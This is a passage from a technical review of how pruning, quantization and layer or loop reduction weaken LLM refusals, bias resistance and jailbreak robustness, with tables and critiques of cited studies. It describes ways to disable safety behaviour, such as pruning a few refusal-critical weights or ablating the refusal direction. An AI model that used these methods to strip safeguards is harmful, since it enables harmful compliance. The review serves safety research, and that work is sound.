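| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 77.85 | 87.14 | 59.5 | 77.85 | 89.35 | 49.5 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 37.00 | 88.67 | 62.0 | 59.54 | 87.90 | 51.5 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 92.36 | 87.31 | 56.5 | 79.50 | 89.61 | 53.5 |
| Minitron-Depth | 87.90 | 35.95 | 66.5 | – | – | – |
| Minitron-Width | 87.90 | 35.60 | 63.0 | – | – | – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – | – | – | 35.00 | 81.18 | 46.5 |

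*Percentages. Higher is better in every column.*

### Plain harmful requests

The misuse scores are the most trustworthy of the three. The judge that did poorly on jailbreak answers agreed with the human labels on all 13 misuse answers and on 10 of 12 XSTest answers. These samples are small, but plain requests and refusals are also easier to label.

Dense Llama refused 87% of the misuse requests. Unstructured pruning with Wanda lowered that to 78%, and 2:4 pruning with Wanda lowered it to 60%, roughly tripling the share of requests the model failed to refuse. SparseGPT reduced refusals less, but 2:4 pruning was again worse than unstructured pruning. The test uses up to 700 prompts and has a margin of error of three or four points, so the 18-point gap between the two Wanda results is far too large to be chance.

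Qwen's misuse score was also lower with 2:4 than with unstructured pruning, but only by two or three points, which could be noise. Qwen also kept more of its maths and knowledge under pruning than Llama did. On this evidence, the 2:4 pattern can weaken refusals greatly in one model and hardly at all in another of similar size.

Von Rad and colleagues measured refusals, not harmful compliance. The Llama model pruned to 2:4 sparsity with Wanda solved only 4% of grade-school maths problems, so many of its answers to harmful requests were probably of little use. Useful answers to these requests must have risen less than non-refusals, but the scores don't show by how much.

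If the XSTest figure is the share of harmless prompts answered, combining it with the misuse score gives a rough refusal gap. With Wanda, Llama's gap falls from 44 points when dense to 39 after unstructured pruning and 25 after 2:4 pruning, and Qwen's falls from 45 to 37 and 28. SparseGPT gives the same order on both models. But dense Llama would then refuse 43% of harmless prompts, which seems too high for a recent chat model, so the gaps are weaker evidence than the misuse scores.

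Quantization preserved refusals much better. With 4-bit weights, Llama refused slightly more misuse requests than its dense version. Qwen refused about 1.6 points fewer with AWQ and 3 points fewer with GPTQ, which is at the edge of the noise. SmoothQuant barely changed either model's misuse score.

Minitron-Depth refused only 36% of the misuse requests, although its average safety score is 86. Both Minitron versions are base models without safety training, and Minitron-Width, which kept all its layers, refused just as rarely, so the low rate does not show that removing layers destroys refusals. *UNICOMP* therefore does not test the safety of ordinary layer pruning.

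### Jailbreak scores that can't settle the question

The reversal on Qwen comes entirely from the jailbreak test, on which both unstructured versions scored 35.00 and both 2:4 versions scored 81.94. Without that test, Qwen's average retained score with Wanda is 95 for unstructured pruning and 87 for 2:4. With SparseGPT, the averages are 97 and 91. GPTQ's low safety scores also come from the jailbreak test, since its misuse scores are close to those of the dense models.

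A more serious problem than the unreliable judge is that 13 of the 19 scores in the jailbreak column also appear in the misuse column, identical to two decimal places and mostly for a different model or method. For example, 59.54 is both the misuse score of Llama pruned to 2:4 sparsity with Wanda and the jailbreak score of Qwen quantized with GPTQ. 35.00 appears three times, for two pruned models and one distilled model.

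The tests use different prompts, so this many exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone may have copied some of the numbers into the wrong cells. If so, both the absolute rates and the comparisons between models are unreliable. The jailbreak scores are therefore poor evidence that unstructured pruning is more dangerous than 2:4, or that GPTQ is more dangerous than AWQ.

### Whether accuracy predicts refusals

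Von Rad and colleagues argue that accuracy does not predict safety in compressed models. They ranked 17 compressed models by retained performance and by retained safety and found a correlation of −0.04, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics scores, however, correlated strongly with performance, at 0.73 to 0.90.

Averaging the paper's four retained performance scores reproduces its published correlation of −0.04 between performance and the safety average. Using only the misuse scores instead of the safety average raises the correlation to 0.83, or 0.80 without the two Minitron models, so the published result depends on the jailbreak and XSTest scores. In these tests, models that kept more of their general ability tended to keep more of their refusals of plain harmful requests.

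This weakens the claim that accuracy and safety are unrelated, but accuracy tests still can't replace safety tests, because refusals and particular abilities can decline at very different rates. Llama pruned to 2:4 with Wanda kept 68% of its misuse refusals but only 6% of its grade-school maths score. This may be because a refusal needs only a few right words at the start of an answer, while a maths solution can fail at any step.

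Testing the dense model also can't reveal every risk, because an attacker can tamper with a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after someone prunes it.

### Quantization at 8, 4 and 3 bits

*UNICOMP* tests two levels of precision but uses a different method for each, so it can't isolate the effect of using fewer bits. In their 2025 study of mixed precision, Lu and colleagues compared AWQ and GPTQ at 8, 4 and 3 bits on Llama-2-13B-Chat, measuring fairness, moral judgment, and robustness to misleading wording and unfamiliar inputs.

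At 8 bits, AWQ and GPTQ both stayed close to the dense model. At 4 and 3 bits, AWQ's scores mostly held and it did better than the dense model on moral judgment, although its fairness score fell at 3 bits. GPTQ lost more than 10% on misleading wording and dropped sharply on moral judgment. Its MMLU accuracy barely changed at 4 bits, so an engineer who checked only MMLU would have missed these losses.

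Lu and colleagues also report a "refusal rate", but it counts answers such as "I don't know", neutral answers and, in some tests, output that matches none of the allowed labels, rather than refusals of harmful requests. The GPTQ models often failed to give a valid answer when the prompt included several worked examples, which raised this rate. A higher rate therefore often indicates a damaged model rather than a more cautious one.

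In their August 2026 benchmark of small models, Lin and colleagues found that bit width had almost no effect on ethics scores with GPTQ. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B at 8, 4 and 3 bits scored within 1.2 points of the 16-bit models. Lin and colleagues recommend GPTQ over AWQ, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues' results suggest.

Model size may be part of the reason. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, AWQ lowered the ethics score from 65.7 to 57.6, while GPTQ raised it to 69.3. On Qwen2.5-7B, both methods left the score within 0.1 points of the original. The two papers also used different test suites and different generations of models, so neither gives a general ranking of the methods.

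An unchanged average can also hide many changed answers. Rath and Maliakkal cite a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, while the overall bias scores changed by less than 2%. Refusals could change in the same way. A quantized model might answer some harmful requests that the original refused and refuse as many that the original answered, so the refusal rate would stay the same even though the model had new weaknesses.

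### Toxic text and stereotypes

Bias tests measure another behaviour that developers try to train into chat models, although they involve no refusals. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, compared pruning and quantization on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models of Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions. They removed 10 to 60% of the weights, sometimes in 2:4 or 4:8 patterns.

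Heavy pruning often had opposite effects on toxic writing and stereotyped choices, which were measured separately. Toxicity scores fell as the models lost the ability to write fluent English. After heavy magnitude pruning, the scores came close to zero because the automatic classifiers rated broken text as harmless. Stereotyping was tested with questions that asked the model to choose between groups of people. With the better pruning methods, bias on these questions stayed about the same or grew as accuracy fell.

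Instruction training had also reduced only one of these problems. It brought toxicity close to zero, but the dense Tülu-2-13B scored slightly higher for bias than Llama-2-13B on one test (8.4 against 7.2). A chat model can therefore produce little toxic text and still show bias, before or after compression. The pruned models began to differ clearly from the originals at around 40% sparsity, while Xu and colleagues found that quantization mostly preserved the original levels of toxicity and bias, even at 4 bits.

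In a 2026 experiment, Rath and Maliakkal examined newer chat models' answers to 12,148 individual questions from BBQ, a bias test, whose text gave too little information to answer them. Each question had three options: the stereotyped answer, another answer and "unknown", which was correct. Each model answered every question five times. The table gives the results for Wanda. A question is "newly biased" if the dense model never chose the stereotyped answer but the pruned model did at least once.

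| Model | Stereotyped answers, dense | At 50% sparsity | At 70% sparsity | Newly biased questions at 50% | Newly biased questions at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 1.3% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 41.1% | 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 7.9% | 47.8% |

Rath and Maliakkal interpret the results at 70% as new stereotypes that emerge when pruning damages a model's training. For Gemma, random guessing explains the results better. A model that guessed at random would choose each option a third of the time, and Gemma chose the stereotype 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time. Five independent guesses would include at least one stereotyped answer on 87% of questions, so the 59% figure for newly biased questions could arise without any real prejudice.

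Mistral at 50%, by contrast, had a share of stereotyped answers far above chance, although its perplexity had hardly changed. This is the study's best evidence that pruning can make a fluent model more biased, but it comes from one of three models.

It also weakens the paper's general claim that Wanda is more dangerous than cruder methods because its damage is harder to notice. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning raised the share of stereotyped answers from Phi to about a third, while Wanda left it slightly below the dense model's level.

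Rath and Maliakkal also conclude that pruning is categorically riskier than quantization, because 48 to 59% of previously unbiased questions changed under pruning, compared with at most 21% of answers under quantization. The pruning figures come from 70% sparsity, which more than quadrupled Gemma's and Phi's perplexities. At 50% sparsity, Gemma's and Phi's figures are well below 21%, and only Mistral's is above it.

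*UNICOMP* compares sparsity patterns on CrowS-Pairs, another stereotype test in which lower scores are better. Dense Llama scored 4.6. Wanda raised the score to 26.4 with unstructured pruning and 53.5 with 2:4 pruning, while SparseGPT raised it to 13.8 and 31.8. Qwen's score stayed below 1 after unstructured pruning and rose to 3.8 and 7.9 after 2:4 pruning. The 4-bit versions of both models scored within two points of the originals.

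The same paper also reports how often the models refused requests that invite stereotypes. Dense Llama and both unstructured versions refused all of them, while both 2:4 versions refused 85%. Qwen was again less affected than Llama, and both of its 2:4 versions refused every request.

### Combined trustworthiness scores

Several benchmarks combine many such measures into a single trustworthiness score, which can hide differences in how compression affects each measure. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best known. According to Rath and Maliakkal, it found that the effects of compression vary widely between measures such as fairness, toxicity and robustness.

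*LLMCBench*, the 2024 comparison by Yang and colleagues, shows how. It includes LLM-Pruner, a structured method that removes whole channels (rows or columns of the matrices), and gives each method a trustworthiness score:

$$\text{score} = 100\sqrt{\frac{r^2 + t^2}{2}}$$

Here $r$ is the retained score for robustness to misleading text and $t$ is the retained score for truthfulness. Squaring gives the larger number more weight, although Yang and colleagues chose this kind of average to stop outliers from skewing the results. If a model's robustness rose to 130% of the original and its truthfulness fell to 60%, it would score 101 and appear undamaged. Neither test measures refusals, so a good score for structured pruning would be weak evidence that refusals survive it.

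### Ethics and fairness by sparsity pattern

The benchmark by Lin and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a stricter pattern does more damage, because it includes 4:8 as well as 2:4. They pruned three chat models and gave them questions about right and wrong. They didn't test refusals. The ethics scores were:

| Version | Gemma-1.1-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82.19 | 81.29 | 83.78 |
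| SparseGPT, unstructured | 81.12 | 80.05 | 84.29 |
| SparseGPT, 4:8 | 77.36 | 76.74 | 83.99 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 72.92 | 66.02 | 82.12 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 80.90 | 77.18 | 84.42 |
| Wanda, 4:8 | 74.87 | 74.98 | 83.86 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 73.08 | 59.61 | 82.20 |

In all six combinations of model and method, unstructured pruning did best, 4:8 came next and 2:4 did worst. The 4:8 and 2:4 versions have the same share of weights removed, so the difference between them must come from the pattern. That difference is more than 15 points with Wanda on Llama but less than two on Qwen, where the pattern also had little effect on misuse refusals.

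Von Rad and colleagues also found, in their own ethics tests, that models lost more after 2:4 pruning than after unstructured pruning. With Wanda, Llama retained 89% of its ethics score after unstructured pruning and 72% after 2:4 pruning, while Qwen retained 98% and 92%. The two groups used different calibration text, so the result is less likely to depend on one particular sample.

The ethics scores are harder to interpret. In *UNICOMP*, the 2:4 Llama made with Wanda scored 27.6% on MMLU, barely above guessing. A model that can no longer handle multiple-choice questions will also fail multiple-choice questions about morals, whether or not its values have changed. The lower ethics scores are therefore good evidence that the 2:4 pattern damages models more, but not that it damages safety more than it damages everything else.

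Fairness scores changed less regularly, and on Llama pruned with Wanda they rose while ethics scores fell. Lin and colleagues measured fairness at 36.0 for the dense model, 31.8 after unstructured pruning, 46.2 with 4:8 sparsity and 72.0 with 2:4. Taken literally, these scores would make the most damaged version twice as fair as the original. The high fairness score also raises the 2:4 version's overall trustworthiness score to 55.3, almost equal to the unstructured version's 55.4, although the 2:4 version did worse on ethics, privacy and robustness.

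A fairness test in *UNICOMP* suggests an explanation. Its prompts press the model to say which of two social groups it prefers, and the model earns credit for not choosing. Dense Llama always chose and scored 0, while the 2:4 versions scored 44 with Wanda and 39 with SparseGPT. Von Rad and colleagues think the 2:4 models had become worse at following instructions, so the pressure no longer worked on them. Lin and colleagues also included preference between groups in their fairness score, so the same effect may explain part of the rise they measured.

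## Why the pattern of removal might change vulnerability

With half its weights removed, Llama-3.1-8B refused far fewer plainly harmful requests when the zeros followed the 2:4 pattern than when they could fall anywhere. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the pattern made little difference. One explanation for the Llama result is that a rigid pattern breaks refusals unusually easily. The argument has four steps:

1. Refusals depend on a small share of a model's weights.
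2. Pruning methods score weights on ordinary text, which doesn't reveal that these few are important.
3. A rigid pattern removes some weights that a free choice would keep.
4. Removing weights in patterns, or whole layers at a time, therefore harms refusals more than removing weights one by one.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that pruning methods give safety-related weights low scores and remove them, while the model still writes fluent text. They make this claim about both unstructured and patterned pruning but don't test it, since their experiments compare quantization settings. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) raises a similar concern about removing whole structures.

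The argument has an internal tension. If the critical weights score low on ordinary text, unstructured pruning removes them too, and imposing a pattern makes little difference. A pattern can do extra harm only by removing weights that unstructured pruning would have kept, and those scored fairly well on ordinary text. The extra harm therefore depends heavily on where the critical weights rank, and there is little direct evidence on that.

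### How few weights refusals depend on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for refusing but little for anything else. They scored the importance of each weight in two Llama-2 chat models, first on harmful requests paired with refusals and then on ordinary instructions, and selected those that ranked high only for refusals.

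Removing less than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights in this way made nearly all harmful requests succeed, even without a jailbreak. Average accuracy on six language tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Random guessing on these tests gives 37.5%, so a drop to 50% would erase about two fifths of the model's lead over guessing. Removing less than 1% of the weights seriously weakened resistance to jailbreaks, while accuracy stayed above 53%.

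Refusals also depend on weights outside these 3%. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, including those that ordinary tasks also use, refusals disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Some of these weights therefore matter for ordinary language too, and a pruning method calibrated on ordinary text should protect them. This overlap was larger in the attention blocks than in the MLPs.

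Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, which can overstate the harm. They tested only Llama-2 chat models because few strongly safety-trained models were public at the time. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies that reach similar conclusions with 1 to 5% of "neurons", a word Wei and colleagues use for single weights.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for weights with the opposite role, which help a model produce harmful answers once a jailbreak has got past its refusals. The weights they found make up about 0.0005 to 0.001% of all parameters, or some 40,000 to 80,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing them sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks in that model and in two larger Qwen2.5 models. The models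 mostly kept their other abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing a random set of weights of similar size did not sharply reduce harmful answers.

The same weights also seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Removing weights that Orgad and colleagues identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks, and a little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Pruning therefore disrupted the models' ability to produce harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them.

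Pruning can thus make a model refuse more as well as less. The models in this experiment turned down some harmless questions about personal finance. The weights that support refusals and those that support harmful answers both matter relatively little for ordinary tasks, because both teams selected them that way. A method calibrated on ordinary text could therefore remove many of each, and nobody can tell in advance which loss will have the larger effect. Wei and colleagues also found that removing the weights *least* important for refusing made Llama-2 slightly more resistant to jailbreaks.

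How concentrated these weights are depends on training. Orgad and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through its published training checkpoints and found that the harmful-answer weights became easier to separate from the rest, especially after preference training. They found no separation in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, once they disabled its refusals. The claim that safety depends on few weights is therefore well supported for some heavily trained chat models and doubtful for others.

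### What ordinary calibration text misses

To see what pruning does to refusals inside a model, researchers often look at the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that many chat models refuse when the residual stream points far enough along one particular direction. The calculation takes the average stream over harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones:

$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

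Here $h$ is the stream at a chosen layer and token. Researchers try many layers and tokens and keep the direction that best controls refusals. Removing that direction from the stream makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) repeated this on compressed versions of Llama-2-7B Chat and Llama-3-8B Instruct. They pruned half the weights without a fixed pattern, using either magnitude pruning or Wanda, which they calibrated on either ordinary instructions or harmful requests with refusals. For quantization they used AWQ and LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method. The table shows how similar each compressed model's refusal direction is to the original model's, where 1 means identical, and the success rates of two kinds of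 attack.

| Version | Similarity to the original direction | Plain harmful requests that succeed | Requests with an attack suffix that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, dense | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Wanda, refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| AWQ / LLM.int8() | 0.996 / 0.996 | – | – |
| Llama-3, dense | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |
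| Wanda, refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| AWQ / LLM.int8() | 0.994 / 0.99 | – | – |

*Plain requests omit the usual chat formatting, which may explain why dense Llama-2 already answers 16% of them.*

A single direction still controlled refusals in every compressed model. In four of the five pruned models, the best direction came from a different layer or token than before compression. In the quantized models, it came from the same layer and token and pointed almost exactly the same way. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this is why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

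Their results fit that explanation poorly. In both models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions did, yet the attack suffixes worked less often. In Llama-3, calibrating on ordinary instructions left the direction in its original place, with a similarity of 0.90, but the suffixes' success rate rose from 1% to 13%. They reported no attack rates for the quantized models and relied on earlier studies for the claim that those models are safer.

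The change may also be smaller than the low similarities suggest. When the best direction moves to another layer or token, the comparison is between directions from two different places in the model, which can differ widely even without pruning. In an intact Qwen3-1.7B, Azizi and colleagues measured a similarity of only 0.53 between the direction after 21 layers and the one after all 28. The best direction moved by at most two layers in the pruned Llama models, so the move probably explains only part of the drop in similarity.

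When the calibration data included refusals, suffix attacks succeeded about half as often on the pruned Llama-2 and a third as often on the pruned Llama-3. This supports the claim that calibrating on ordinary text misses some of what refusals need. But the benefit could be smaller on unfamiliar requests, because the calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, and only 100 were used for testing. All the pruning was unstructured, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pattern makes the problem worse.

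Chhabra and Khalili also tried to restore the original direction. Their repair, AIRD, changes the matrices that write to the residual stream in the layer where the dense model's direction was found:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^\top W$$

The added term strengthens the part of the matrix's output that already points along $r$, and the small number $\alpha$ sets how much. For the Llama-2 model calibrated on ordinary instructions, the repair cut the success rate of suffix attacks by 41%, from 24% to about 14%, which is still above the dense model's 9%. Accuracy on five ordinary tests changed by at most two points.

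However, some of the published reductions are hard to reconcile with a test set of 100 prompts. One Llama-3 version reportedly improved by 18.4% from a success rate of 1%, but that rate is one success in 100 prompts, so the only possible reductions are 0% and 100%. The repair also fills in the zeros in the matrices it changes, so those matrices would no longer fit a 2:4 pattern.

### How many critical weights a pattern removes

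Suppose that 3% of a matrix's weights are critical for refusals and scattered at random, and that each of them scores higher than every non-critical weight in its group. Unstructured pruning at 50% can then keep them all. A 2:4 pattern has to remove a critical weight only when a group of four contains three or four of them. With $p = 0.03$, the share of critical weights it removes is

$$\frac{4p^3(1-p)\cdot 1 + p^4 \cdot 2}{4p} = p^2 - \frac{p^3}{2} \approx 0.0009$$

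The first term in the numerator covers groups with three critical weights, which lose one, and the second covers groups with four, which lose two. The denominator is the average number of critical weights in a group. The share of critical weights removed is about 0.09%. On these assumptions, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 500,000 critical weights, and the pattern removes about 450 of them. With 4:8, the share is about 0.0005%. Losses this small could hardly explain the drop in Llama's refusals.

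The argument depends mostly on the assumption about scores, and the findings of Wei and colleagues count against that assumption. They picked critical weights partly because those weights were not among the most important for ordinary tasks, so the weights are unlikely to score higher than their neighbours in every comparison. Their ranks could be almost anywhere below the top.

In the eight-weight row used earlier, 2:4 removed a weight of 0.6 and kept one of 0.3. The same thing happens to critical weights with middling scores. If a share $v$ of the weights in a row score higher than a given weight, and neighbours' scores are independent, then 2:4 removes it whenever at least two of its three neighbours score higher. The chance of that is $3v^2(1-v) + v^3$:

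| Weights that score higher | Unstructured, 50% | 4:8 | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| 40% | 0% | 29% | 35% |
| 60% | 100% | 71% | 65% |
| 75% | 100% | 93% | 84% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.7% | 97% |

*Chance that each method removes the weight.*

The table is symmetrical. A pattern removes as many weights from the upper half of the ranking as it keeps from the lower half. 2:4 is much worse than unstructured pruning for the critical weights if they mostly rank just above the middle, but better if they mostly rank just below it. If their ranks are random, every method removes half of them.

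A pattern therefore harms refusals more only if ordinary calibration ranks most of the critical weights in the upper half. The fewer it ranks there, the weaker the case against the pattern. The argument could still hold, but only if the critical weights fall in a fairly narrow range of ranks, and no one has measured where they fall.

A pattern could also do serious harm if critical weights are clustered. The 2:4 pattern removes two weights from every group of four, however high their scores. When critical weights fill whole groups, it therefore removes half of them, while unstructured pruning could keep them all.

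Attention heads could produce such clusters. Each attention block in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, which work in parallel. A matrix at the end of the block combines their outputs, and each head supplies 128 adjacent inputs out of 4,096, or about 3% of every row. If refusals depended on one head, the weights applied to its output would fill 32 consecutive groups of four in each row, and a 2:4 pattern would remove half of them.

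Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, found some evidence that attention heads matter for safety. They studied six vision-language models, which read both images and text. They nearly silenced one head at a time and measured how much the model's internal response to harmful requests changed. Models with larger total changes tended to lose more safety when pruned, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But six models are too few to establish a rule, and Wei and colleagues weakened refusals less, for a given loss of accuracy, by removing whole heads that distinguished harmful from harmless requests than by removing selected single weights.

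If critical weights form clusters as wide as an attention head, 4:8 should be as harmful as 2:4, because the clusters also fill whole groups of eight. The ethics scores in the 2026 benchmark of small models don't fit that prediction, since 4:8 did better than 2:4 in every comparison. But ethics scores may be a poor guide to refusals, so a refusal test with both patterns would be more informative. If a whole row is critical instead, the pattern should make no difference, because unstructured Wanda also removes half of every row.

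If the critical weights are spread evenly across 32 equal layers, deleting 8 layers removes 25% of them, almost 300 times the share that 2:4 sparsity removes in the first calculation. If they are concentrated in a few layers, layer pruning could remove anything from none to all of them. Chhabra and Khalili found the refusal directions in the dense Llama models in layers 12 and 14, while many pruning methods delete deeper layers. Deleting deeper layers might not affect how the direction forms, but the model still needs later layers to turn it into a written refusal.

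Quantization slightly changes nearly every weight, whether critical or not. It isn't designed to remove weights, although it rounds some small ones to zero. The near-identical refusal directions in the quantized Llama models suggest that these small changes mostly have little effect on refusals, at least with AWQ and LLM.int8().

| Method | Critical weights removed, if scattered and top-scoring | If clustered |
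|---|---|---|
| Unstructured, 50% | 0% | 0%, if no row is more than half critical |
| 4:8 | 0.0005% | Up to 50% |
| 2:4 | 0.09% | Up to 50% |
| 8 of 32 layers deleted | 25% | 0 to 100% |
| Quantization | 0%, but nearly all change slightly | The same |

*Assumes that 3% of the weights are critical. For layer deletion, "scattered" means spread evenly over the layers, and scores don't matter.*

Counting removed weights predicts damage only roughly, because it treats all critical weights as equally important and ignores SparseGPT's adjustments, which can make up for some of the missing ones. It also doesn't show how many critical weights a model can lose before its refusals fail.

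### A direct comparison on vision-language models

Li and colleagues also compared the patterns directly by using Wanda to prune the language part of two vision-language models to 50% sparsity, with and without the 2:4 pattern. They used an automatic judge to count unsafe answers to harmful requests. "Usefulness" is the average score on two ordinary tests of understanding images and documents.

| Version | Qwen2-VL, unsafe answers | Qwen2-VL, usefulness | Qwen2.5-VL, unsafe answers | Qwen2.5-VL, usefulness |
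|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.8% | 85.9 | 1.9% | 90.8 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 22.2% | 76.1 | 14.5% | 88.6 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 23.4% | 57.4 | 13.9% | 84.1 |

Pruning made both models much less safe, but the pattern had almost no further effect on safety. The pattern did greatly reduce usefulness, by nearly 19 points on Qwen2-VL. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the four-step argument, in which the pattern harms safety in particular.

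The averages combine opposite results from the two safety tests. On one, 2:4 pruning led to more unsafe answers than unstructured pruning in both models, and on the other it led to fewer. The differences were three to six points on tests of about 500 items each, close to the margin of error. Both models are also from the Qwen family, and the pruning pattern had little effect on refusals in the text-only Qwen-2.5-7B either. Testing a vision-language model built on Llama would be a more demanding check.

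Li and colleagues suggest that a 2:4 pattern might preserve refusals because it forces the method to keep two weights in every group of four, including some safety-related weights that unstructured pruning would have removed. They use this to explain why their repair helped the 2:4 models less, but they don't test it separately. The explanation fits the lower half of the ranking table, where 2:4 keeps some low-scoring weights.

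The choice of pruning method affected safety far more than the choice between unstructured and 2:4 sparsity. After unstructured pruning with Wanda, 14.5% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.1% with SparseGPT, although the SparseGPT version scored slightly lower on usefulness (87.3 against 88.6).

### Losing refusals without losing weights

Models can also refuse fewer harmful requests without losing any weights. The looped models that Azizi and colleagues tested in October 2026 run the same block of layers several times, and whoever runs the model can choose fewer loops to save time. With two loops instead of its usual four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its score on grade-school maths, but it gave real help with 20.5% of harmful requests, up from 3.8%.

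To check whether this happens whenever a model does less computation, the team also removed layers from ordinary dense models, including Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the main results:

| Version | Maths solved | Refusals, harmful prompts | Refusals, harmless prompts | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 4 loops | 77.5% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 2 loops | 69.2% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% |
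| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 4 loops | 80.0% | 88.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 2 loops | 78.3% | 86.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| 1 loop | 51.7% | 59.6% | 13.3% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 28 layers | 73.3% | 80.3% | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| 27 layers | 63.3% | 78.4% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 14 layers | 0.8% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 6.2% |

Harmful compliance rose from about 10 of 260 answers to about 53 of 258 at half depth, which is far too large a rise to be chance. Nearly all the answers were fluent, so broken text can't explain the rise. The maths scores are less certain because the test had only 120 problems. The larger Ouro model lost almost nothing at two loops, so halving the depth isn't always dangerous.

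Azizi and colleagues conclude that models lose refusals faster than any other ability measured. At one loop, all three models compared had lost a larger share of their refusal gap than of their maths score, but the difference was clearly more than chance only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

A simple classifier trained on the shallow models' internal states could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, its AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. But after one loop, the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.49 to its final orientation. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which kept more of its refusals, the similarity was already 0.84.

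Removing the direction from Ouro-1.4B at full depth reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13%. Adding it to Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop raised them from 32% to 91%, but also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, adding the direction raised both kinds of refusal about equally, so it wasn't a reliable repair.

This suggests another way compression could weaken refusals. A model may need little computation to recognise harm but more to turn that recognition into a refusal. A method that cuts the computation short could then prevent the refusal, even if it kept every weight that matters for refusing.

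Deleting layers from an ordinary model differs from stopping Ouro early, however. Ouro applies the same set of weights repeatedly, so stopping early keeps every weight and takes the output after fewer passes. In an ordinary model each layer has its own weights, so deleting layers removes steps that no other layer performs. With half its layers deleted, Qwen3-1.7B was as broken as the 7-layer version described earlier, whose nonsense the judge misclassified as refusals.

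The mildest cuts are a fairer comparison. With one layer removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 86% of its maths score and 97% of its refusal gap. With two removed, it kept 63% of its maths score and 89% of its refusal gap, but only about a third of its answers to harmful prompts passed the test for fluent text. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also kept more of its refusal gap than of its maths score when it lost one layer. In these two models, removing the first layers reduced maths ability more than it weakened refusals, which is evidence against the claim that removing layers is especially bad for safety.

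That evidence comes from models of under two billion parameters, with layers removed to imitate a lower loop count. Methods that choose layers carefully, or repair the model afterwards, can leave a short model far more capable. These experiments don't show whether such a model would still refuse harmful requests.

Azizi and colleagues reduced this vulnerability in looped models by changing the safety training. Standard safety training corrects the model's answer only after the last loop, but they corrected it after a randomly chosen loop for each training example. When Ouro-1.4B ran only one loop, standard training made it safe mainly by making it refuse too much, including 86.5% of harmless prompts. Training at random depths lowered that figure to 58.5%, still too high for practical use, and raised the refusal gap from 0.12 to 0.40. The advantage held in three training runs, and the maths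 score at full depth was the same as before training.

Training at random depths worked better on Huginn-0125, a looped model with up to 32 loops. After standard training, the model helped with 3.1% of harmful requests at the full 32 loops and 19.4% at four. After training at random depths, it helped with at most 4% at every depth tested.

### General damage, incapacity and the fixed 50%

The simplest rival explanation for the Llama result is that a 2:4 pattern makes the model worse at almost everything, probably including at refusing harmful requests. In the *UNICOMP* comparison, the four pruned Llama models ranked in the same order on grade-school maths as on refusing plain harmful requests, which fits this explanation.

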